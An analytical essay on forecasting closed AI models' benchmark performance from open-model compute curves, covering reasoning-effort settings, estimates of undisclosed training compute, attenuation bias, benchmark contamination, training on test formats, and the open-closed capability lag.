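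### One model, five scores

A reasoning model's benchmark score can vary with its reasoning setting. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks commercial models, lists OpenAI's model at five settings. On its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, the model scores 43 at the low setting, 52 at medium, 55 at both high and extra-high, and 57 at maximum.

Training compute is the same at every setting, but inference compute differs a lot. According to Artificial Analysis, a task takes 3.6 minutes and costs $1.42 at the low setting, compared with 22.2 minutes and $6.24 at the maximum.

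If we treat the index as a percentage, going from 43 to 57 adds 0.56 to the log-odds. Getting the same gain from training compute would take about five times as much compute on the slope that Mertens and colleagues found across all their models, and about 16 times as much on the flatter slope for larger models. These multiples are only rough, because the slopes come from a different test. Still, a setting that a user picks from a menu can change the score as much as most of the differences between developers that forecasters try to estimate.

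The ECI has the same problem. Epoch AI labels many entries with the setting it used, and these vary: "high" for GPT-5, "xhigh" for GPT-5.2, 32,000 tokens of thinking for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64,000 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the 13 models that define the reasoning trend are "Pro" versions, which OpenAI markets as using more computation per answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scores three points higher than plain GPT-5.5, about what the trend gains in two and a half months. Some of the trend's rise of 14 points a year may therefore come from larger inference budgets, but we can't determine how much from the index alone.

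### Adding reinforcement learning to the compute total

Including reinforcement learning (RL) in the training compute on the horizontal axis is more accurate than leaving it out, but it fixes very little. RL is often only a few percent of the total, as the R1 example shows, and no curve with a sensible slope would predict a six-point gain from a few percent more compute.

Adding pre-training and reinforcement learning compute together treats every operation as equally valuable. A better formula would have a separate term for each stage, so that a FLOP of reinforcement learning could count for more than a FLOP of pre-training. To fit that formula, forecasters would need to know how compute was split between the two stages for many models, but they know this for only a handful.

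RL compute is also harder for outsiders to estimate. They can estimate pre-training compute from the number of parameters and the amount of text. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and then learns from them, which takes about six more. An outsider who knows the parameter count would still need to know how many attempts the model made, how many tokens it generated, and how many attempts the developer discarded.

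### Fixing the inference budget

Forecasters could also compare models only at the same inference budget, so that differences in scores would reflect the models rather than the inference setting. But they would have to choose a unit for measuring the budget, and that choice affects the ranking.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1 with about a third of the output tokens and about 40 percent of the cost. A limit on tokens would therefore favor Astra slightly more than a limit on dollars. Neither limit measures computation, because a token from a large model takes more operations than one from a small model, and a price includes a margin the company chooses. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20 percent less per token than GPT-6 Astra, so the same dollar budget buys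 25 percent more tokens from it, regardless of how much computation each token takes.

Spending more on a run doesn't reliably produce a better score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in a run that cost $24,200 and used a standard set-up. It scored 100 percent in a run that cost $4,100 and used software adapted to OpenAI's models. thezvi quotes both results from the benchmark's organizers in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Budgets are only comparable between models if the surrounding software is comparable too.

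A curve of scores against inference budget is therefore more useful than a score at any one budget. Artificial Analysis already publishes something close to this for GPT-6 Astra. With similar curves for open models, a forecaster could see whether a closed model's lead holds at every budget or appears only when it runs for 20 minutes. These curves are easy to produce in principle, since anyone with enough hardware can run an open model at any length. Curves for closed models can only cover the settings the company offers, and companies don't disclose how much compute "high" or "max" uses.

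### Fitting reasoning models separately

Fitting separate lines, as Epoch does, is the most practical of these fixes because it gives the new recipe its own constants and needs no information about reinforcement learning or inference. Forecasters could do the same with compute on the horizontal axis, using open reasoning models such as R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss.

Separating reasoning models from the rest leaves a smaller and less uniform sample. "Reasoning model" covers both R1, which had relatively little reinforcement learning, and Grok 4, which had a great deal. Fitting one curve to both would push that difference into the residuals, or into a developer effect that changes with the next release. The category is also becoming less useful. Epoch's rule includes GPT-4.1 and the version of Qwen3-235B that answers directly, and if nearly every new model counts as a reasoning model, separating them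 would mean discarding the old data.

A curve fitted on Llama 2 and other models from that period describes a training recipe that no frontier developer still uses, and keeping those models in the sample makes the fit look more certain than it is. I expect the best forecasts to come from recent open reasoning models tested at several stated inference budgets, with a wide margin of error for how much reinforcement learning the closed developer did.

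## The undisclosed training compute of closed models

A forecaster needs to know how much compute a developer used to train a closed model before placing it on a curve of performance against compute, but few companies disclose this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, lists training compute among the subjects they disclose least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be due to the new indicators and companies added that year.

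Forecasters therefore depend on outside estimates, which range from simple arithmetic on published numbers to guesses that could be wrong by a factor of 30.

### How outsiders estimate compute

In *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, Epoch AI prefers to calculate training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, using the 6-FLOP rule. This leaves little room for error but requires both numbers, which most developers of closed models, unlike most developers of open ones, don't disclose.

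Without those numbers, an estimate can start from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

*Utilization* is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run actually achieves, typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs. For example, OpenAI wrote that training iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days of work on a V100 chip. A V100 can do 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, so at 30 percent utilization the total is

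2,500 × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

For a closed flagship model, the number of chips and the training time are usually uncertain too. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, relies on second-hand reports of both. Compute estimates also depend on the number format used in training, because Nvidia's H100 chip does twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

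Cost gives another way to estimate training compute. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, $30 million buys 10 to 20 million hours, or between 1.1 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 30 to 50 percent utilization. But "a few tens of millions" could mean $50 million or more. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a factor of nine.

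When too little is known about a closed model's hardware or cost, Epoch sometimes estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-curve of score against compute on models with known compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Because closed models are probably more efficient than Llama 3, Epoch fits the curves only on models at least as efficient as that family.

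To check this method, Epoch AI hid the compute of several models and tried to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. The worst estimate, for DeepSeek-V2, was 4.6 times the true compute. Overall, the estimates were quite accurate by the standards of this field. But every model in the published test was open, so the test doesn't establish that the method can estimate a closed model's compute from its scores.

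Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by how far their 90 percent intervals extend in either direction: up to a factor of 3 for "Confident", 10 for "Likely", and 31 for "Speculative". Assigning the grades takes some judgment. Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, but a more recent table labels the same figure "Likely".

### Which closed models have an estimate

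That table, from 2026, lists compute next to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It puts Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26, Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10^26, GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.3 × 10^25. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and the range for GPT-5 runs from about 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27.

There is no public training compute figure for o1 or o3, for GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.5, for Claude Opus 4 through 4.7, or for Gemini 2.5 Pro through 3.1 Pro. In 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. Someone has quite possibly trained a larger model since then whose compute is not publicly known.

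Outsiders know more about how much compute whole companies use than about how much goes into individual training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity available to five leading developers, including OpenAI. A company's total only sets an upper limit on the compute used in a single training run, because companies also use the same kind of chips for research, experiments and customers' requests.

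### Estimates that assume the answer

An estimate of training compute based on benchmark scores can't be used to test whether open models predict closed ones, because the method assumes that they do. The hypothetical Developer A from earlier gets 3.2 times as much from its compute as open developers do. Its model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 60 percent, while the open curve predicts 50. A forecaster who doesn't know the model's compute would read it off the open curve at 60 percent and get 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Plotted at that estimate, the model falls exactly on the curve, because its efficiency advantage has been counted as extra compute.

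The same thing happens whatever the developer's real efficiency is. If M is its multiplier and C its true compute, the forecaster's estimate is M × C, and the gap between the model and the curve is always zero. (With many benchmarks, individual scores still scatter around their curves, but the median estimate removes the overall gap.)

Epoch AI recommends excluding compute estimates based on benchmark scores from any analysis relating benchmarks to compute, and its database has a field for filtering them. In a mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate compute for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. It probably did the same for GPT-4 Turbo, GLM-4-Plus and GPT-4.5, since the list places them directly after Gemini 1.5 Pro and gives no other method. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2, it combined benchmark scores with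 evidence about hardware.

The filter may miss some less obvious cases. Inflection AI said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch raised this to 10^25 FLOP because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much. The estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 started from the likely size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose figure came from benchmark scores. Both estimates depend partly on the assumption that better models used more compute, although neither used a fitted curve directly.

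Public statements about cost can be too vague to confirm a benchmark-based estimate of training compute. Epoch's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is consistent with a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that training cost "a few $10M's". But 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would also be consistent with that statement. If the lower figure were correct, the model would be more than three times as efficient as the curve assumes, and we couldn't tell from the stated cost.

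The method is of little use for current models. Epoch AI doesn't apply it to reasoning models, whose scores may relate to training compute differently. Epoch also declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because algorithms had improved since the models used in the fit were released, so the estimate would have been too high. It has since removed the figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, at least from the 2026 table.

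### Random errors make the curve too flat

Suppose a forecaster uses hardware or cost instead and avoids the circularity. The estimates are still noisy, and noise on the horizontal axis does more than widen the error bars. It spreads the points out sideways without changing their heights, so the best-fitting line becomes flatter. Statisticians call this *attenuation*. If x is the true log₁₀ of compute and u is an independent random error in the estimate, then in a large sample

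fitted slope = true slope × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u)).

The fraction is close to 1 when real differences in compute are much larger than the errors. In Mertens and colleagues' dataset, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as models at the 5th, a standard deviation of roughly one order of magnitude. Training compute varies much less among frontier models at any given time.

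The table applies the formula to Epoch's three grades, assuming normally distributed errors and a true slope of 0.8. True compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude in the broad sample and half an order of magnitude in the frontier sample. The last column assumes that a curve fitted on open models is accurate and is used to predict a closed model's score from its estimated compute. It gives the 90 percent range around a prediction of 50 percent, counting only the error in the compute estimate.

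| Grade of compute estimate | Fitted slope, broad sample | Fitted slope, frontier sample | Range around a 50% prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 0.74 | 0.60 | 41–59% |
| Likely (factor of 10) | 0.58 | 0.32 | 31–69% |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | 0.44 | 0.19 | 23–77% |

A forecaster who fitted a line to closed frontier models using "Likely" compute estimates would get less than half the true slope. Errors in those estimates would alone account for the flattening, but it could be mistaken for evidence that closed developers get poor returns from scale or that the open curve doesn't transfer. Controlling for developer and release date flattens the slope further, because the controls remove some of the real variation in compute but leave most of the error.

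The formula assumes that estimates scatter around the true value. But if an outsider knows only that two models each cost a few tens of millions of dollars, they would naturally put both in the middle of the range, and the true values would then scatter around the estimate. This kind of error makes the fit noisier but doesn't flatten it. Epoch's figures probably contain both kinds, so the slopes in the table are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

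### Constant errors look like efficiency

Misestimating the compute of all of a developer's models by the same factor shifts the fitted line along the compute axis without changing its slope. If outsiders estimate every OpenAI model at a third of its true compute, the models look three times as efficient as they are. The measured efficiency multiplier is the true multiplier times the factor by which compute was underestimated, and benchmark data can't separate the two.

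An outsider could easily make such errors by assuming the same wrong utilization for every run by one company, or by leaving out reinforcement learning. Even a company's own engineers would have to decide what to count as training compute. Epoch AI, for example, includes the compute of any pretrained model used as a component but records fine-tuning separately.

### How much compute did GPT-4.5 use?

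Mertens and colleagues estimate GPT-4.5's training compute at 10^27.6, or 4.0 × 10^27, FLOP. That is ten times Epoch's current figure for the same model and about eight times its figure for Grok 4.

The regression makes GPT-4.5 look surprisingly weak, because it predicts a score of 94 percent on MMLU-Pro and the model actually scored 84.6. The prediction starts from Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 percent after the correction for guessing, or −0.84 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 had 10^3.7 times as much compute, which adds 0.789 × 3.7 = 2.92, and shared progress between the two release periods adds 0.69. The total is 2.77, or 94 percent.

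The table shows the same calculation with two figures from Epoch. The last column gives the gap between predicted and actual scores as a multiplier on compute, after allowing for shared progress.

| Source of the compute figure | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted score | GPT-4.5's efficiency relative to Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 4.0 × 10^27 | 94% | 0.04 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 88% | 0.46 |
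| Epoch AI, mid-2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 80% | 2.7 |

GPT-4.5 therefore looks like a very poor, slightly disappointing or fairly good use of compute, depending on which compute estimate a forecaster accepts. These predictions leave out the regression's separate effect for OpenAI, because that effect depends on estimates of OpenAI's compute. GPT-4.5 was also among the models used to fit the regression, so changing its compute estimate would change the coefficients somewhat.

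The highest figure is very hard to believe. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even 100,000 H100s running at full 16-bit speed for 165 days would perform only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, about a third of the figure assumed in the regression. At a realistic utilization of 30 to 50 percent, Epoch's ranges give a total of 9 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

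The implied cost is also too high. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, 4.0 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic would cost about $5.6 billion, more than the roughly $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on all research and training compute in 2024. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the growth in training compute across earlier GPT generations. The regression's estimate for GPT-5's predecessor is four times that.

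A possible explanation is that GPT-4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model and the figure counts all its parameters instead of just the active ones, as the dataset seems to do for DeepSeek V3. OpenAI hasn't published the architecture, so this is a guess.

The mid-2025 figure, by contrast, is probably too low. It is below the whole hardware-based range. If it came from benchmark scores, an underestimate like this would be expected for a model less efficient than the ones in the fit, because such a model scores lower than they would with the same training compute.

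With Epoch's 2026 figure, most of the shortfall goes away, and the remaining three points are well within the normal variation between models. Compute then explains about 83 percent of the rise in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, which is still a large share but weakens the claim that compute more than accounts for the rise. Epoch's figure is also uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction.

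### Do open models really need a tenth of the compute?

Missing compute figures can mislead as much as wrong ones. When Epoch AI announced the ECI in an online forum, a commenter noted that the best open models seemed to have used about a tenth of the compute of the best closed ones, and asked how to interpret this. Someone guessed in reply that the main reason was the limited compute data for closed models, especially recent ones, and added that closed developers pay much less attention to models below 10^25 FLOP. Another reply, evidently from Epoch's staff, explained that Epoch prioritizes frontier models for evaluation, so its coverage of smaller models is patchier.

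The rows below use data from Epoch AI's 2026 table. Each pairs a closed model that has a compute figure with an open model that has a similar ECI score.

| Closed model (ECI) | Compute (FLOP) | Open model (ECI) | Compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142) | 3.3 × 10^25 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 (142) | 4.0 × 10^24 | 8 |
| GPT-5 (150) | 6.6 × 10^25 | Kimi K2.5 (148) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 11 |
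| Grok 3 (139) | 3.5 × 10^26 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (140) | 3.5 × 10^24 | 100 |
| GPT-4.5 (138) | 3.8 × 10^26 | DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 (137) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 115 |
| Grok 4 (147) | 5.0 × 10^26 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146) | 4.2 × 10^24 | 119 |

The ratio varies from 8 to 119, so the average depends mostly on which closed models have a compute figure. The three largest ratios all come from unusually large training runs. The models without a figure probably used less compute. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, and gave o3 as an example. If o3 were in the table, its ratio would be about 15 or less, since DeepSeek-V3.2 has nearly the same ECI score.

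Some of the gap is probably real. Several of the open models came out months after their closed counterparts, so their developers had time to learn from the closed models, and some may have trained on those models' outputs. But the table reverses the ranking in the MIT regression, where OpenAI was about 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek. Much of that disagreement must come from the compute figures, because the regression's figure was about 18 times Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek V3 and about ten times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5. A forecaster has little basis for a correction factor when the two datasets disagree even about which developer is more efficient.

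### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires some developers of general-purpose models to record their training compute in technical documentation, which they must give to regulators on request, but it doesn't require them to publish the figure. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission.

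Public disclosure rules mostly concern training data. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that the EU requires a public summary of the datasets behind each general-purpose model. California's AB 2013 has a similar aim. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published the required documentation by the deadline, in varying depth, while xAI challenged the law in court. A description of the data might help a forecaster guess at its quality, but it gives no compute figure without token and parameter counts.

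The AI Act provides for a public list of models with systemic risk. This could help with borderline cases, such as the 22 models that Epoch AI believed in mid-2025 were below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP but couldn't confidently rule out. For a frontier model, knowing that it is over the threshold adds almost nothing, because models trained with 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP would both be on the list.

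## Whether benchmark scores mean the same for open and closed models

Even if a closed developer published its exact training compute, a forecaster would still have to assume that a 70 percent score reflects the same ability in the closed model as in the open models used to fit the curve. Three things can make that assumption false. *Contamination* means that the training data contained test questions or close copies of them. *Training on the test task* means that the model practiced the test's subject and question format without seeing the questions themselves. *Elicitation* is whatever a tester does to get good results from a finished model, such as wording prompts, providing tools and writing the software that runs it.

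All three usually raise scores. If they raise open models' scores more, the curve fitted to those models is too high, and so is any forecast it gives for a closed model. The forecast is too low if they raise the closed model's score more.

### Contamination

The rule about direction applies to forecasts that start from compute. Forecasts from one benchmark to another, like those of Ruan and colleagues, can err in the opposite direction. Suppose some open models would score 50 percent on both a public and a private test without contamination, but contamination raises their public score to 60. A forecaster using their scores would predict a private score of 50 for any model with a public score of 60. That forecast would be too low for an uncontaminated closed model.

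There is some evidence of contamination among open models. The maintainers of the Open LLM Leaderboard wrote that some instruction-tuning datasets included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and that scores on these tests had stopped reflecting general performance. Both are among the benchmarks whose capability boundaries jumped on the old leaderboard. A compute curve fitted to open models' scores on these tests would probably overpredict the scores of closed models whose developers had filtered their data properly, but outsiders can't tell which developers have done so.

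A developer can check its training data for contamination directly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, searching for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Outsiders without access to the training data have to look for signs of contamination in the scores instead.

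Zhang and colleagues tried this with two mathematics tests. MATH-500 was public before any of the models in their sample came out. AIME 2025, a competition exam for American high school students, became public in February 2025, so only models released later could have trained on its questions. For 90 models, the team fitted

log-odds(AIME 2025) = α + β · log-odds(MATH-500) + γ · after + ε

where "after" is 1 for models released after the exam and 0 for earlier ones. If newer models had memorized the exam, they should do better on it than their MATH-500 scores predict, and γ should be positive. To keep the comparison fair, the team used only the range of MATH-500 scores that both groups covered.

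The estimate of γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The team found no clear sign of inflated scores overall but could not rule out modest contamination.

The result makes a very large, widespread effect unlikely, but the test wasn't sensitive enough to say much more. With a p-value of 0.15, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to more than twice the estimate. If the true shift were exactly as large as the estimate, a study of this size would find a significant result only about 30 percent of the time. (Both calculations assume an ordinary two-sided test.)

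A much larger study of the same design would also miss some kinds of contamination. The regression estimates one average shift, so it could miss a few badly contaminated models among many clean ones. If newer models had also been trained on more of MATH-500, both scores would rise and hide the effect. Most importantly for forecasters, the equation has no term for whether a model is open or closed, so it can't show whether contamination helps one group more than the other.

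A significant result would also have been ambiguous. Many models released after February 2025 are reasoning models, and reasoning training may help more on a hard exam than on MATH-500. That difference alone could produce a positive γ. The team justified the equation by assuming that both scores follow S-curves in pre-training compute, but its own plots of frontier models show no gain from compute on MATH Level 5 or on a mock AIME. The two scores could still be correlated because both depend on mathematical ability, but then anything that changes one score relative to the other could look like contamination.

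### Practice on the format and subject

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue in *Training on the Test Task* that training models on the kinds of tasks benchmarks test may matter more than leaked questions. For example, some developers add instruction data to pre-training, rewrite documents as questions and answers, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. The authors treat such practices as legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

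Their study covers 56 open base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is pre-training compute, r is the score from random guessing, and c is the point on the log-compute scale at which scores start to rise above it. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. On the Llama 2 line, 7 points on MMLU are worth about twice the compute.

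The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead disappeared on both tests.

Another experiment used only the older models and compared fine-tuned versions with untouched copies. The fine-tuned versions led by about as much as the newer models had. Training both groups further removed the lead.

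The newer models may have learned more than tricks. Someone who has worked through 600,000 mathematics problems is better at mathematics, and the same may be true of a model. For MMLU, though, there is good evidence that the newer models led mainly because of the format. MMLU normally shows a model four answers and asks it to choose a letter. When the researchers instead checked which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question, the newer models had no significant lead.

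The format also mattered on ARC-C and HellaSwag, which normally use the continuation method. Newer models had no significant lead on these benchmarks until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format. Leaked questions can't easily explain a lead that appears and disappears with the format.

Results were more mixed on the harder benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard. The middle column below shows the newer models' lead as a share of the gap between the best and worst models, so that easy and hard tests can be compared.

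| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, as a share of the full range | After identical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.0% | No significant lead |
| MMLU | 15.3% | No significant lead |
| GPQA | 14.5% | No significant lead |
| MMLU-Pro | 13.7% | Down 19%, still significant |
| MuSR | 12.1% | No significant lead |
| MATH Level 5 | 10.0% | Down 33%, still significant |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 9.7% | Down 40%, no longer significant |

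The leaderboard's maintainers had considered GPQA and MuSR free of contamination because access to GPQA's questions is restricted and MuSR was new. Newer models still led on both until every model had been trained on similar questions. Keeping a test secret or writing a new one therefore doesn't remove the advantage a developer gets from training on the same kind of question.

The MIT team based its estimates of developer efficiency on MMLU-Pro, where newer models kept most of their lead after practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their practice questions were a poor match, since most had four answer choices and MMLU-Pro has ten. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four choices, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Practice could therefore account for part of the differences the MIT team found between developers, but these results don't show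 how much.

### What practice does to a curve fitted on open models

Some of what looks like efficiency in open models may be preparation for the test. Qwen 1.5 appears much better than Llama 2 at equal compute, and Pythia, an older family, appears to learn nothing from scale because its MMLU scores stay near chance. After identical fine-tuning, all three families followed similar curves. Models trained on both English and Chinese text also led those trained mainly on English, by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, until the same fine-tuning removed the difference. (Many of the bilingual models were also newer, so this is partly the same result again.)

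The measured benefits of better training data may need the same correction. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the best corpus from Li's team was filtered using a popular post-training dataset as an example of good text. Some of the corpus's advantage on MMLU may therefore come from containing more text that resembles test questions.

The direction of the forecast error depends on which open models are in the sample. Models from before late 2023 had less practice on benchmark-style tasks than a current closed model, so a curve fitted on them forecasts scores that are too low. If the sample mixes generations and the newer models are also larger, the fit attributes some of the benefit of practice to compute. The slope is then too steep, and forecasts for a much larger closed model can be too high.

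Open models' scores follow compute much more closely once the models have trained on the same number of practice questions. Among the older models, compute explained 63 percent of the variation in MMLU scores before this training and 95 percent after 64,000 questions. Scores also began to rise above chance at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP instead of 10^22, so small models became useful for prediction.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely pairs of benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models. Average tau was 0.52 without fine-tuning and 0.76 with it, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs.

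After fine-tuning, a single principal component explained 86 percent of the variation in scores. The researchers suggest that the additional components in ordinary scores may reflect which tasks each model had trained on. If so, the first premise of the inference from open to closed models is better supported than it appears from raw scores, because capabilities share a simpler structure once models are equally prepared. But a forecaster who uses the smaller components to predict a closed model's raw scores would be relying on open developers' choices of which tasks to train on, and a closed developer may have chosen differently.

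Neither study tested a closed model. Outsiders don't have the weights, so they can't fine-tune a closed model under the same conditions as an open one. The newer study also tests no model larger than 14 billion parameters and uses only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, which excludes most benchmarks used to test frontier models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that training on proprietary task data could be difficult to correct for, and closed developers spend billions of dollars on data and training environments.

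### Prompts, tools and software

Differences in elicitation probably make forecasts for closed models too low more often than too high, because closed developers often report scores from software adapted to their own models, while leaderboards run open models in one standard set-up. The bias reverses if a tester knows how to get good results from the open models but not from the closed one.

Testers run a model through a *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the test. To compare the effect of the harness with that of training compute, suppose a closed model scores 60 percent on a set of agent tasks with a standard harness and 80 percent with one its developer has adapted to the model.

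Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope at which ten times more training compute would raise a score of 60 percent to about 77 percent. At their flatter slope for larger models, the same increase in compute would raise the score to only 71 percent. Changing the harness in this example would therefore affect the score more than a tenfold increase in compute.

Gaining all 20 points from compute would take about 18 times as much compute on the steeper slope and about 126 times as much on the flatter one. These multiples are rough, because both slopes come from a multiple-choice exam and may not describe agent tasks.

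A forecaster who fitted a curve on open models in the standard harness should compare its prediction with the closed model's 60 percent score. Using the 80 percent score would make the closed model look far more efficient than it is, because the extra points came from software that the open models didn't have. But the lower score may understate what customers can do with the closed model if they can also use its developer's software. Forecasting that performance would require testing open models with equally well-adapted harnesses, and few testers would do that much work for dozens of models.

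### Is the gap wider on unseen tests?

If contamination and practice raise open models' scores more than closed models' scores, open models should fall further behind on tests that their developers couldn't prepare for. Several organizations have measured how many months open models lag, but they used different tests and methods.

Epoch AI compares the best open and closed models on the ECI. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a range based on other organizations' data. AISI later compared models on its own evaluations of hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Developers probably have less opportunity to prepare models for a government's own evaluations than for popular public benchmarks.

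*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article in the commercial newsletter SemiAnalysis, measures how long it took an open model to overtake two closed ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues chose four recent agent benchmarks, partly to limit memorization, and ran most of the tests themselves.

| Source | What it compares | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
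| Epoch AI | ECI, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, trends report | Other organizations' data | 4 to 8 months |
| AISI, cyber evaluations | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyber evaluations | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Recent agent benchmarks | 4.8 and 6 months |

In AISI's figures for 2025, open models lagged closed ones by about two months more on AISI's own evaluations than on outside data. This fits the idea that the gap is wider on unseen tests, but the two measurements also cover different subjects, and closed developers may have been further ahead in hacking than in general knowledge or mathematics.

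The newer figures show less of a difference between the ECI and the cyber tests. AISI's current range is four to seven months, and Epoch's average of four months may be too low. Epoch also puts the gap at 8 ECI points, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months apart. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. Individual models in Epoch's table also trail by more than four months. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026, but Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Part of the apparent difference between the two measures could therefore come from how each organization counts months.

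The SemiAnalysis results are also evidence against the gap being much wider on fresh tests. Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after 6. Cloutier and colleagues say that open models took 8.5 months to catch up in the previous era and that this time halves with each new era. The 4.8-month figure fits that claim, but 6 months is about 70 percent of 8.5.

Even a new benchmark may resemble tasks a model was trained on. The article acknowledges that developers can easily improve on public benchmarks by building training environments that closely imitate the tasks. Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, has a higher composite score in the article than the closed Claude Fable 5, yet the SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and largely to the limits of benchmarks as a measure of real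 work.

Kimi K3 did much worse on a test of hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI jointly tested it on ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets toward exploiting 41 vulnerabilities found after 2023 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, although it beat GLM-5.2 and set a new high for open models.

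So the same open model, K3, leads a top closed model on one set of agent tasks and trails badly on another. This could be because its developer prepared for popular agent benchmarks and not for writing exploits, because closed developers put more effort into hacking skills, or because the testers' set-up suited K3 poorly. ExploitBench isn't a clean test of unseen questions either, since information about known browser vulnerabilities may be available online.

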